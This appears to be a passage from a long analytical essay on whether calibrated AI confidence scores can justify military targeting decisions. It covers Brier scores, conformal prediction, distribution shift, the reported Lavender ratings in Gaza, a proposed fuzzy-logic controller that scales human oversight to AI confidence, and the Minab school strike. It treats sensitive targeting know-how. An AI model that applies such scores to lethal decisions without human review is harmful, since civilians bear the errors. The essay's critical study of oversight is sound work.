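ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, three times each. Some were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Brier scores ranged from 0.103 to 0.367. Someone who picked one of the four options at random and always stated 25% confidence would expect 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse than that. The worst, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was also one of the company's newer models. Nearly all of its stated confidences were either around 25% or above 80%.

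The paper also concludes that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. The evidence for this is thin, since the two models had the same Brier score to three decimal places, and the Brier score doesn't measure calibration alone. A more telling result is that several reasonably accurate models scored worse than the random guesser.

Models that reason at length before answering may do better. In the life-expectancy test, the correlation between stated confidence and true probability averaged 0.94 for reasoning models and 0.48 for the others. But calculation helps with life-table questions, and the advantage may not carry over to other kinds. ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark, AbstentionBench, on which training models to reason could make them worse at declining unanswerable questions. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning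 Models* (September 2026) still treats overconfidence as a problem. It proposes training a model on confidence targets derived from the model's own sampled answers, before further training by trial and error. This method improved both calibration and discrimination across 16 benchmarks.

### Temperature scaling and the problem of subgroups

Temperature scaling is a simpler repair that works on any model whose raw numbers are available. It divides every raw number by a constant T before applying softmax. Developers choose the T that gives the true categories the highest probability overall on labelled cases kept out of training. If T is 2, the raw numbers 3, 1 and 0 become 1.5, 0.5 and 0, and the score for "missile launcher" falls from 0.84 to 0.63. The order of the categories stays the same, so the label and the accuracy don't change.

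A single constant can correct a model that is overconfident across the board, but it can't correct errors that cancel out. Consider 1,000 nominations, all with a score of 0.90:

| Location | Nominations | Correct | Wrong | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open terrain | 800 | 760 | 40 | 95% |
| Towns | 200 | 140 | 60 | 70% |
| Total | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 90% |

The score is perfectly calibrated overall, so a reliability diagram would show a point exactly on the diagonal. But towns account for 60 of the 100 errors and only a fifth of the nominations, and they are also where a wrong strike is likely to kill the most civilians. An analyst who handles only urban cases sees a score of 0.90 every time, although 30% of those nominations are wrong.

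The obvious remedy is to calibrate towns separately, which requires enough urban cases with known answers. With 200 cases, the estimate of 70% has a margin of error of about six percentage points. With 20, the margin is about 20 points, too wide to tell a good system from a poor one. Towns, seasons, sensors and times of day also vary, and dividing the cases further leaves fewer in each group. The single building on the analyst's screen has no record of past cases at all, so a calibrated score for it always describes a group of cases that somebody has chosen.

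### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a list of labels and guarantees how often the list will include the right one. It works with any classifier.

Suppose developers set aside 99 labelled pictures that they did not use for training. For each picture, they compute a strangeness value, which is one minus the probability the model gave to the true category. They sort the 99 values and use the 90th smallest, say 0.80, as a cut-off. For a new picture, the software then lists every category with a strangeness value of 0.80 or less, which means a probability of at least 0.20. If the model gives probabilities of 0.45 for missile launcher, 0.40 for lorry and 0.15 for tractor, the software lists "missile launcher or lorry".

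The list will include the true category at least 90% of the time if the new picture comes from the same source as the other 99. Its strangeness value is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and in 90 of those places it is no higher than the cut-off. In general, with n labelled cases and a tolerated error rate of α, the cut-off is the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉th smallest value, where the brackets mean rounding up. This holds even if the model is poor, although a poor model produces longer lists.

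For an analyst, "missile launcher or lorry" is more useful than "missile launcher, 0.45", because it names the alternative to rule out. But the 90% describes the procedure over many pictures, so the analyst can't tell from it whether the list for this particular picture includes the true category. The guarantee is also compatible with the figures in the table, since lists that are right for 95% of pictures from open terrain and 70% of those from towns are right for 90% overall. Developers can run the procedure separately for each group, which takes as many labelled cases as before. Statisticians have proved that, without further assumptions, no method can extend the guarantee to every individual input unless the lists become too long to be useful.

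### When conditions change

Temperature scaling and conformal prediction both use past cases and assume that new cases will resemble them. That assumption fails under distribution shift, when the conditions in which people use a model differ from those in which developers trained or tested it.

A clear military example is an experimental US Air Force program for recognising targets, which Military Times dates to 2021. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program performed well when its sensor viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an angle. When it was given data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above, it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" while its confidence was 90%, Major General Daniel Simpson said. He blamed the training data. These are round figures from a spoken account of one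 test, but rounding can't explain a 65-point gap.

Softmax allows such a gap because it compares the categories with each other and has no term for how unfamiliar the picture is. A temperature fitted at the oblique angle would not have helped, because the developers would have chosen it to suit pictures on which the program did well.

Maven's accuracy also varied with conditions, according to figures Bloomberg published in 2024. Military Times reports that Maven correctly identified roughly 60% of objects, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that its rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of the Bloomberg report, adds that the training data emphasised deserts and that the success rate dropped elsewhere. These figures are historical, so they can't show how accurate Maven is now. A system that is right 30% of the time in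 snow is perfectly calibrated if it displays a confidence score of 0.30, but the figures don't include Maven's scores, so they can't show how well calibrated it was then.

Developers can respond to a shift by retraining. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on Project Maven, describes a case from Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. The algorithms were not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks, so US personnel gathered more satellite images and had the algorithms retrained overnight. Retraining may well have made them more accurate, but it also produced new models, and nobody could assume their scores were calibrated until someone had tested them on fresh cases.

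New cases are hard to get in war, unlike in weather forecasting, where there is no opponent and forecasters learn each day whether it rained. Probasco and colleagues point out that an adversary hides its most valuable equipment, which is often rare to begin with. The enemy also adapts to the software. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged.

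### Feedback after strikes

To learn how often a score of 0.90 is correct, an army has to find out what the nominated targets really were, but it mostly investigates the ones it attacked. If commanders strike only nominations that score above 0.80, they learn little about the rest, including how many real targets the program scored too low. Even at the sites they strike, the evidence may be under rubble in enemy territory, and the organisation that assesses the strike is usually the one that carried it out.

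The result can also depend on the score itself. If a report lists Christo among the enemy dead because he had a seven, and the developers later test the scoring program against that report, they will count his death as a success for the program.

The United States has cut the staff needed for better feedback. In March 2026, Military Times, citing Politico, reported that Hegseth had cut the staff of the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence by about 90% and the civilian-casualty assessment team at Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, from ten people to one.

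Outsiders can supply only part of the missing evidence. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for Airwars and The Intercept, Shabibi (2026) found that civilian harm rose when the United States introduced AI into its targeting in Somalia, and found no evidence that the technology reduced it. This counts against the claim that AI made strikes safer there. It can't show how well calibrated the software was, because harm also depends on how many strikes commanders order, where, and with what weapons.

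### Scores calibrated to the records

Testers who can't inspect a site may treat its record in an intelligence database as the correct answer. They then measure how often the program's output agrees with such records. This rate shows how often the program is correct only if the records are accurate.

Suppose a program labels 1,000 sites "military" with a score of 0.95, and the database agrees in 950 cases. The program would look perfectly calibrated on a reliability diagram. Now suppose 60 of the 950 matching records are out of date, because those sites have become civilian, and the 50 disagreements are all the program's mistakes. Only 890 labels are correct, so the program has made 110 errors rather than the 50 counted in the test. Testing against more records from the same database won't reveal the problem, and temperature scaling will fit the scores to the database's errors.

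The school in Minab had a record of this kind. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, relaying Bloomberg's account of the Pentagon inquiry, reports that US databases still identified the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility years after it had become a school. An analyst had reportedly noticed changes there by 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. A test based on that database would have counted the label "military" as correct for the school.

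*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites sources who blamed the people who gather intelligence and build the target lists. It adds that AI would have been unlikely to make the same error, but that depends on what data the software uses. A program comparing old and new satellite images might well have flagged the added walls and the separate entrance, but one trained to reproduce the database's labels would probably have reproduced the wrong label too.

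To find such errors, testers need a source of answers that doesn't share the database's mistakes. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times investigation, mentions automatically comparing the database with public services such as Google Maps and sending anomalies to a person for review. To check calibration, analysts could also take a random sample of nominations, including rejected ones, and classify each site from current images without seeing its score. They would need enough urban sites to assess towns separately, and would have to repeat the check whenever the developers retrained the model or the war moved to a new area.

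## Why a calibrated score does not explain a recommendation

Suppose an army carries out all these checks and its scores turn out to be perfectly calibrated, in towns as well as in open terrain. The operator still has to decide about one target at a time, and can't tell from a score of 0.90 whether this is the one in ten that the program has got wrong. The argument that a score can't replace an explanation has three premises and a conclusion:

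1. Operators review recommendations in order to catch errors that the system has missed.
2. To catch them, an operator needs to know what a recommendation rests on, including where the evidence came from and how old it is.
3. A confidence score does not contain this information, even if it is perfectly calibrated.
4. An operator who has only the score therefore cannot do the job.

If 1,000 targets each have a score of 0.90 and 100 of them are errors, an operator who accepts them all lets through 100 errors. If the operator instead rejects 100 targets using only the score, the choice is random, and the operator can expect to remove ten errors and lose 90 genuine targets. The expected error rate among the remaining 900 is still 10%.

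An operator can sometimes catch an error without knowing how the program arrived at its label, for example by sending a drone over the building, seeing children in the yard and rejecting the target. But drones and time are scarce, and an operator who doesn't know what a recommendation is based on can't tell which check is worth making. The operator will also find it hard to judge how much weight to give new evidence that is less decisive.

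### Two targets with the same score

A program might label two buildings "military", each with a score of 0.90. For the first, a warehouse, it has three independent sources: drone video from yesterday, and an intercepted call and an informant's report from this week. For the second, a walled compound, it has only a ten-year-old entry in an intelligence database. The program gives such entries 0.90 because nine in ten of them are still correct.

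An operator who knows this will treat the two buildings differently. The warehouse could be civilian only if several things had gone wrong at once, so the main question is whether the equipment is still inside. The compound's label depends only on whether its use has changed in ten years, which one recent image might settle. The database entry for the school in Minab depended on the same kind of fact. An operator who sees only two identical scores has no reason to look at the compound first.

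Errors in old records also tend to occur together. If a garrison left a district eight years ago, every entry for that district may be wrong, even though nine in ten entries across the country are right. A commander who approves 20 targets from that district in one night might expect two of them to be mistakes, when all 20 could be.

### Adding a report to a score

In practice, operators usually have some other evidence besides the score. To combine the two, they need to know how far they overlap.

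A likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence. It is how many times more likely the evidence is if the site is military than if it is civilian. Multiplying the odds before the evidence by this ratio gives the odds after it. Suppose 10% of the sites a program examines are military, so the odds before the evidence are 1 to 9. A calibrated score of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1. The evidence behind the score must therefore have a likelihood ratio of 81, since 1/9 × 81 = 9.

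Now an informant reports soldiers at the site, and such reports are nine times more likely for military sites than for civilian ones. If the report is independent of everything behind the score, the odds that the site is military rise to 81 to 1, a probability of 98.8%. But the informant may be repeating the same rumour that somebody entered in the database, in which case the report adds nothing and the probability stays at 90%. Among 1,000 such targets, about 12 would be civilian in the first case and 100 in the second.

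The correct multiplier is

P(report | military, score) / P(report | civilian, score)

The likelihood ratio is 9 for an independent report, 1 for pure repetition and usually in between for partial overlap. A ratio of 3 would raise a 90% probability to 96.4%, or about 36 errors per 1,000. The score does not indicate which ratio to use. If the report is pure repetition, an operator who assumes it is independent will make about eight times as many mistakes as expected.

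Evidence against a target raises the same problem. Suppose a new image shows a playground, which is nine times more likely at a civilian site than at a military one. If the program has not processed the image, the probability falls from 90% to 50%. If it has, the 90% already reflects the playground, and an operator who lowers it for that reason counts the evidence twice.

*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, advises analysts to corroborate an identification with other kinds of intelligence, such as phone signals or human sources, unless the certainty is close to 100%. This is sensible, but it works only if the analyst knows which intelligence the program has already used. Phone signals would do little to corroborate the rating of Christo, the resident in Airwars' story, because his calls to soldiers may already have raised it.

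The warehouse's three independent sources have likelihood ratios of about 4.3 each, which multiply to 81, the same as the ratio for the compound's single record. By the same arithmetic, the warehouse's probability falls to 68% if one of its sources turns out to be worthless, while the compound's falls to 10% if its only record does.

### The reference-class problem

Two perfectly calibrated programs can give the same person very different scores. Suppose the first program gives 100 residents of a town a score of 0.70, and 70 of them are fighters. The second also takes people's occupations into account:

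| Group | Residents | Fighters | Score from the second program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traders who supply the garrison | 25 | 4 | 0.16 |
| Everyone else | 75 | 66 | 0.88 |
| Total | 100 | 70 | |

If Christo sells bread to the garrison, the first program gives him a score of 0.70 and the second gives him 0.16. Each score matches the frequency in the group it describes, so neither program has made a mistake.

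Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. Everyone belongs to many groups with different proportions of fighters, and those proportions alone don't determine which group to use. The twentieth-century philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended the narrowest group with reliable statistics. That is reasonable advice, but groups soon have too few past cases as they narrow, so in practice the developers' choice of inputs determines the group.

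An analyst who knows the town may know that Christo is the baker. Whether this should lower Christo's score depends on whether the program has already used his occupation, so the analyst needs at least a list of the program's inputs. The developers could provide one without explaining how the model works inside.

### "Probably a fighter" and "lawful to attack"

A calibrated score is the probability that one particular statement is true, and the way the developers labelled their data determines which statement. If they labelled people as members or non-members of the enemy army, a score of 0.90 means a 90% probability of membership, which is only part of what the law requires.

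A soldier who has surrendered, or is wounded and can no longer fight, is still a member of the army and would keep a membership score of 0.90, although attacking him would be a war crime. With armed groups that are not state armies, lawyers disagree about which members an attacker may target at any time. The ICRC limits this to people with a continuous combat function, while the United States takes a broader view. A membership score doesn't distinguish fighters from cooks. It also stays the same whether a man is alone at a base or at home with six relatives, although that difference matters a great deal for proportionality.

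A strike also depends on other inferences. Suppose there is a 90% chance that Christo is a fighter, a 90% chance that he is carrying his phone and a 90% chance that the phone is in the building. If these are independent, the chance that all three are true is only 73%. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) warns that people in a war zone often change phones and numbers, and that location data from phones isn't accurate enough on its own for precise attacks.

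Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless?*, describes a hypothetical model that selects men of fighting age with a connection to someone in Hamas' political, military or administrative apparatus. The model could be extremely accurate at finding such men, but Elliott, a war crimes researcher, writes that killing someone based on its output alone would be reckless and criminal.

### Israel's Lavender ratings

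The best-known reports of an army using scores as a threshold for attack concern Lavender, an Israeli program. Six Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham (2024), for the +972 Magazine investigation *Lavender*, that the program rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants, by looking for features they shared with known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. According to a Washington Post report relayed by The Jerusalem Post, factors that could raise a rating included being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and frequently changing address or phone number. Frequent changes of address seem weak evidence, because the war has driven most people in Gaza from their homes.

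About two weeks into the war, according to Abraham, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected. They found that 90% belonged to Hamas, and the army authorised general use of the lists. From then on, officers treated a selection as an order, with "no requirement to thoroughly check why the machine made those choices", as excerpted in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024). One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each person, checking only that the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their military wings.

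The same officer said most of Lavender's errors happened when a militant gave his phone to a son, an older brother or a stranger, and the air force then bombed the new user's home with his family inside. A rating of 95 doesn't reveal this problem, and neither does checking that the target is male. If the screen had shown that the rating depended on a phone number, the officer would at least have known to ask who was using the phone.

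The threshold also changed. The officer said they were under constant pressure to produce more targets, and on days without enough, they attacked people with lower ratings. Even if ratings are perfectly calibrated, lowering a threshold from 90 to 70 adds people who each have a 10–30% chance of not being militants. At its peak, the list contained 37,000 names. If 10% were wrong, that would be 3,700 people. This figure is rough because the error rate could change with the threshold, and the army did not attack everyone on the list.

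The lower threshold brought in police officers and civil-defence workers. A source who had worked with the data scientists told Abraham that the training data also included employees of Gaza's Hamas-run internal security ministry, whom the source did not regard as militants. A rating could be accurate by the developers' loose definition of a "Hamas operative" and still be a poor guide to whom the army could lawfully attack. Human Rights Watch adds that the criteria came from an algorithm rather than the law of war, and that presuming people to be targets because of their data reverses the presumption that they are civilians.

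The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject this account. The Washington Times (2024) quotes a statement that the IDF does not use an AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". In a reply to the Guardian quoted by Elliott, the IDF called Lavender "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources" and denied that it was a list of confirmed operatives eligible to attack. A spokesperson told Abraham that an analyst must independently examine each target. In a longer statement in June, the IDF (2024) objected that the reports relied on unidentified sources. Nadibaidze and colleagues note that the IDF insists human analysts always identify the targets.

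The denial that the IDF tries to predict who is a terrorist is hard to accept as worded. In a February 2023 presentation described by Human Rights Watch, the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, explained a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". The tool rated people on their suspected association with militant groups. Human Rights Watch believes it was either Lavender or a tool based on the same technology.

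The presentation can't show how officers used the ratings months later. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) observes that evidence of this comes mainly from journalists' interviews with intelligence analysts. A former military lawyer, commenting on Elliott's article, urged extreme caution with such anonymous accounts. Elliott notes that the IDF did not explicitly deny the 20-second reviews. He suggests that the IDF designed Lavender to organise intelligence, and that officers, under the pressure of the war, began using it to validate targets. This fits both accounts but remains a hypothesis.

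The IDF's defence is that analysts examine the evidence for themselves. It does not claim that a high rating would be enough.

### A controller that uses confidence to decide who checks

A score can also determine how much checking a target receives. *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, a US Army War College paper by Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff, proposes a controller that would use scores this way. They expect a large war to produce thousands of targets a day, too many for analysts to re-inspect.

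The controller has two inputs, the AI's confidence and the commander's tolerance for risk, both from 0 to 100. It uses fuzzy logic, in which a value can belong partly to two categories. In the paper's example, a confidence of 66 is half "moderate" and half "high", and a risk tolerance of 33 is half "low" and half "moderate". This activates four of the controller's nine rules, each with a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each rule sets a level of human involvement from 0 (minimum) to 1 (maximum). If the four rules set it at 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, for instance, the average is 0.5, which means moderate oversight.

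With maximum oversight, a person verifies every stage. With minimum oversight, software finds the target, chooses a weapon and assesses the risk to civilians and friendly troops, and a person gives only the final authorisation. Moderate oversight is similar to minimum oversight, but a person must inspect the output if the confidence or the risk assessment fails a strict threshold.

This is a more defensible use of a score than Lavender's reported threshold. Analysts with an hour to check targets will find more errors among those scored 0.60 than among those scored 0.95. The commander can also demand more checks in a town full of civilians. But the controller would give the warehouse and the compound the same oversight, although only the compound needs an analyst.

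It also assumes that confidence falls when the AI is likely to be wrong. Lowrance and colleagues recognise that a classifier trained on summer images of exposed targets will probably make mistakes with partly hidden ones in winter. But its confidence may stay high, as happened with the Air Force's target-recognition program when it received data from a different sensor. If the commander is risk-tolerant, those targets would go through with the least checking, and the officer at the end could be the first person to look at them.

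The paper presents a design but does not test it. The controller can accept more inputs, so developers could add the number and age of the sources, and the compound would then go to an analyst. The paper also suggests that a later version could learn from whether people had to correct its past decisions. That version would need regular spot checks, because people can't correct mistakes about targets they don't inspect, and the lack of corrections would look like success.

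### Reliable instruments without explanations

People depend on many things they can't explain, and the philosopher Alex John London draws examples from medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding how it relieved pain, and no one is sure why lithium stabilises mood. Doctors were right to use these drugs because there was good evidence that the drugs worked. London concludes that regulators should demand careful testing for a specific use, and that preferring explainable systems to more accurate ones could harm patients. By the same reasoning, if a targeting program makes fewer mistakes than analysts do, an army that rejects it for lack of explanations may kill more civilians.

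London's argument is convincing against a demand for model explanations. But a doctor who prescribes aspirin knows much of what the decision rests on, including the patient's symptoms and the results of trials, and can check whether the patient takes blood thinners. A nurse may not know how a thermometer works, but knows that it measures this patient's temperature now and that the reading is independent of the patient's complaint of feeling hot, so the nurse can combine the two. An operator with a bare targeting score doesn't have this kind of knowledge.

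Medical trials also record what happened to the patients, while armies often never learn what they hit. The objection succeeds where realistic tests are possible and the results are visible. It succeeds for a radar that detects incoming rockets, because nobody has time to read an explanation and everyone soon finds out whether the rocket was real. Those conditions are much harder to meet when the task is to judge whether a man belongs to a clandestine organisation.

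### Human judgment is opaque too

Analysts can't observe their own reasoning either. In an experiment Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the right. When asked why, none mentioned its position. An analyst's account of why Christo looks like a fighter may be just as unreliable, and it seems unfair to hold software to a higher standard.

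One of Abraham's sources gave a more personal version of this objection. He said the machine worked coldly, and that he trusted a statistical mechanism much more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Everyone in his unit had lost people on 7 October.

Software does not have to meet a higher standard than an analyst, however. The shoppers' reasons were a poor guide to what had caused their choice, but anyone could have checked those reasons by examining the stockings. Similarly, a colleague can check the call records that an analyst cites, whatever actually led the analyst to the conclusion. An operator needs the justification and its provenance from either the analyst or the software. An analyst who wrote only "fighter, 90%" would be no more helpful than the program, except that a colleague could ask the analyst a follow-up question.

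The worry about grief and anger is serious, and a score might restrain an analyst who wants revenge. But someone has to choose the threshold. According to Abraham, officers lowered it when their superiors shouted for more targets, so human emotion still affected the result.

### Confidence as part of an explanation

Dorsch and Moll (2024) argue in *Explainable and Human-Grounded AI for Decision Support Systems* that confidence partly explains a prediction, since the model made the prediction partly because it was confident. They compare this to a doctor who explains a choice of treatment by saying she is confident in the diagnosis. They also argue that an expert's confidence in a claim is normally a reason to believe it, and that this applies to a model treated as an expert.

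A calibrated score is a reason to believe the label, and often a strong one, but it explains very little. An image classifier's label is the category with the highest probability, so explaining "missile launcher" by its score of 0.90 is the same as saying it came first because it had the highest number. The doctor in the comparison is confident "based on the patient's symptoms and test results", which another doctor could check, while a score includes nothing equivalent.

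Dorsch and Moll propose that decision-support systems give people reasons and counterfactuals along with confidence. This is compatible with the argument against giving scores alone.

### Explaining the score with counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. Le, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals*, apply the idea to the score itself. If a user asks why the confidence is U(x) rather than below some value T, the method searches for an altered input x′ that minimises

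‖x − x′‖ + |U(x′) − T|

The first term keeps the altered input close to the original, and the second keeps the confidence score for that input close to T. That score must fall on the other side of T from the original score, and the predicted category must stay the same.

One of their examples is a 63-year-old married service worker with a high-school education who works 12 hours a week. The model predicts an income below $50,000 with 57.8% confidence. If his occupation were "manager", the prediction would be the same but the confidence would fall to 30.1%. In an example from their earlier paper, changing a person's marital status from divorced or widowed to married lowers the confidence from 91.5% to 43.6%.

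A counterfactual would help an operator. It could show, for instance, that Christo's rating depended on his home district. It would also be faithful to the model within its limited scope, because the software would have run the model on the altered input and reported the result. For the compound, an operator might learn that the score would be 0.10 without the database entry. But this information goes beyond the score itself, so counterfactuals support the case for explaining recommendations.

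A counterfactual can involve only the inputs the model uses, so if the age of a record isn't one of them, no counterfactual will include it. An operator also can't tell from a counterfactual whether an input is true.

Overlapping evidence is harder to test. Suppose the program has both the database entry on the compound and a report copied from it, and needs only one of them to give a score of 0.90. Removing either one leaves the score unchanged, so an operator who tests them one at a time could conclude that the label is well supported and doesn't depend on any single source. Removing both would lower the score a lot, but the operator would still need to know where the report came from to discover that the two are one piece of evidence.

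## What an operator would need in order to check the reasoning

An operator can spot such an overlap only if the file shows where each item came from. A reasoning chain does this for a whole recommendation by setting out the evidence, inferences and assumptions step by step, so that someone other than its author can check each one. Because the chain is about the target, not the software, an army could write one even for a building that an opaque program had found.

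### The same recommendation as a score and as a chain

Suppose a program that searches for drone workshops shows an analyst this fictional entry:

> Building 27, Mill Road: drone workshop. Confidence 0.91.

As a reasoning chain, the same recommendation might look like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The enemy army is assembling attack drones in Building 27 as of 14 May. |
| Evidence | Satellite image, 11 May: men unload long crates from a van. Intercepted call, 9 May, in machine translation: a driver agrees to bring "the wings" to Mill Road. Informant's report, 12 May: the building makes drones. Database entry, eight years old: the tenant supplies the defence ministry. |
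| Shared sources | The informant heard about the drones from the driver in the call. |
| Inferences | The crates contain the wings; the wings are for drones; the drones are for the army. |
| Assumptions | The tenant has not changed. "Mill Road" in the call means Building 27. |
| Contrary evidence | The image of 11 May shows no guards and an open gate. |
| Alternatives rejected | Joinery workshop, because of the word "wings". |
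| Missing | A linguist's reading of the call; a current business register; any count of the people inside. |
| What would reverse the conclusion | Another meaning for "wings", or a new tenant. |

Suppose Building 27 is really a joinery workshop. In the caller's dialect, the word for a wing also means the hinged part of a window, as *Flügel* can in German. An analyst who has only the label and the score has no particular reason to suspect this. An analyst who also has the chain can see that the call and the informant's report both come from one driver, and that the business may have moved out years ago. The most useful line is the one about the rejected alternative, because it shows that the only argument against a joinery workshop is a single word in a machine translation, which a linguist could check in minutes.

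Even a linguist who couldn't settle the word's meaning would help, for example by estimating a 60% chance that it refers to drone wings. If the building is a drone workshop with probability 95% in that case and 10% otherwise, the overall probability is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.61. The program's 0.91 could still be right on average for buildings with similar data.

Some errors would remain. The analyst can't tell from the chain that the driver was lying, or that somebody attached the wrong coordinates to the image. A badly made chain can also hide errors of its own, so it needs a few rules:

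- Every item links to the original record, because a summary can misstate it and a language model can invent it.
- Every date is the date of collection. An old photograph that somebody exported yesterday is still an old photograph.
- The claim describes a current use, since that is what the law asks about.
- If the entry under "contrary evidence" is "none", it names the places where someone looked.
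- The condition for reversing the conclusion is something a person could find out before the strike.

Software can fill in most of the dates and sources. The assumptions are harder, because a program may have no field for a possibility its developers never considered. A chain also takes longer to read than a score, and a commander with many targets won't read nine rows for each. If staff have to shorten the chain, the last row is the one to keep, since it lists the facts the decision depends on.

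### ICD 203: likelihood and confidence

US intelligence agencies already require much of this from human analysts under Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), which sets standards for written analysis. The Director of National Intelligence first issued it in 2007 under a 2004 law that followed the September 2001 attacks and the mistaken assessments of Iraq's weapons. Analysts must describe the quality of their sources, including how current the information is. They must also separate evidence from assumptions and judgments, consider alternatives, and, where appropriate, say what would change their level of uncertainty.

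The directive distinguishes between the likelihood that a judgment is true and the analyst's confidence in the basis for it. Likelihood has a fixed scale, on which "very likely" means 80–95% and "almost certain" means 95–99%. Confidence, which analysts usually rate as low, moderate or high, depends on the quality and quantity of the evidence. Analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them.

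The warehouse and the compound both scored 0.90, and under ICD 203 an analyst could call both "very likely" military. But the analyst's confidence in that judgment would be fairly high for the warehouse and low for the compound, which has only a single old record. Low confidence means that one new fact could change the likelihood a great deal, which is a reason to look for that fact before acting.

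"Confidence" means something different in AI than in the directive. A program's "confidence score" is what the directive calls a likelihood, and it does not describe the quality of the evidence. An intelligence officer who sees "high confidence" on a screen could reasonably think that several good sources agree, when the program may have had only one.

ICD 203 has limits as a model for targeting. It governs analysis by the intelligence agencies, and a target list from a command's software may not count as the same kind of product. "Moderate confidence" is also an analyst's opinion, which testers can't easily compare with results. But under the directive, the same government already routinely requires analysts to give reasons, sources and alternatives.

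### Miller's case against recommendations

A chain still supports only one conclusion. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! Hypothesis-Driven Decision Support*, considers this a mistake because people tend to fixate on an answer once software proposes it and look for evidence in its favour, and explaining the answer may only make it more persuasive.

Miller illustrates this with two imaginary friends. Bluster always says which decision is right, even when unsure, and then gives reasons. Prudence asks what you are considering, gives evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you raise, but never gives you an answer. When he described them in a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. This informal survey measured preferences, so it can't show which friend leads to better decisions.

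Miller calls software that works like Prudence "evaluative AI". The user proposes hypotheses, or the software narrows them to a manageable number, and the software then presents the evidence for and against each. He bases this on abductive reasoning, in which a person notices something puzzling, thinks of possible causes, looks for evidence that would support or undermine each, and settles on the best one until something new turns up. With conventional explanations, the user applies this reasoning to the software, trying to work out why it produced its output. Miller wants the user to apply it to the world instead, so that a doctor explains the patient's symptoms and an analyst explains the crates on Mill Road.

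For Building 27, the comparison might look like this:

| Evidence | If it is a drone workshop | If it is a joinery workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Long crates | Expected | Expected |
| "The wings" | Expected | Expected, if the word means windows |
| Supplied the defence ministry | Expected | Possible, since ministries need windows |
| No guards, open gate | Surprising | Expected |

Most of the evidence fits both hypotheses, so it does little to decide between them. The crates, which the chain listed first among the evidence for drones, are about as likely at either kind of workshop, so their likelihood ratio is close to 1. The open gate favours the joiners, and it is the only item that clearly favours either side.

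Miller's paper argues for the approach but doesn't test it. He limits it to decisions that are fairly important, infrequent, and made by people with time to explore the options. The last two conditions rule out much of modern targeting. Another difficulty is that software has already made a recommendation of sorts when it selects which building to show on the screen. It could at least show the building with a question ("What is this site?") instead of a label.

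Users may also fail to think of the right hypothesis. If nobody asks whether a building is a school, the software won't look for evidence that it is one. A standing list of civilian uses, such as a school, a clinic and a home, would avoid this and would fit the legal presumption that a building is civilian when its use is in doubt. Comparing the evidence for each possible use would most help analysts who vet targets, but a commander deciding whether to approve a particular strike also needs the argument for that strike.

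### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, a US strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Most public information about how the school became a target comes from anonymous officials. The fullest account is a Bloomberg investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Officials directly involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry told Bloomberg that two Tomahawk missiles hit the building and its grounds.

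The best-documented death toll comes from Airwars. According to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, Airwars identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children, all aged 13 or younger, and 26 school staff. Airwars puts the total between 157 and 168. Drop Site News, whose reporters interviewed teachers, parents and rescuers, counted at least 156 dead, including 120 children, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* cites the same two figures from Amnesty International.

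Iranian figures are higher and less consistent. The authorities reported at least 175 dead in March, according to Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026). The Associated Press describes state media's figure of 168 as the total, while other outlets say state media counted 168 children plus 14 teachers. Some reports may have mistaken the total for the number of children, especially since 168 is also the top of Airwars' range.

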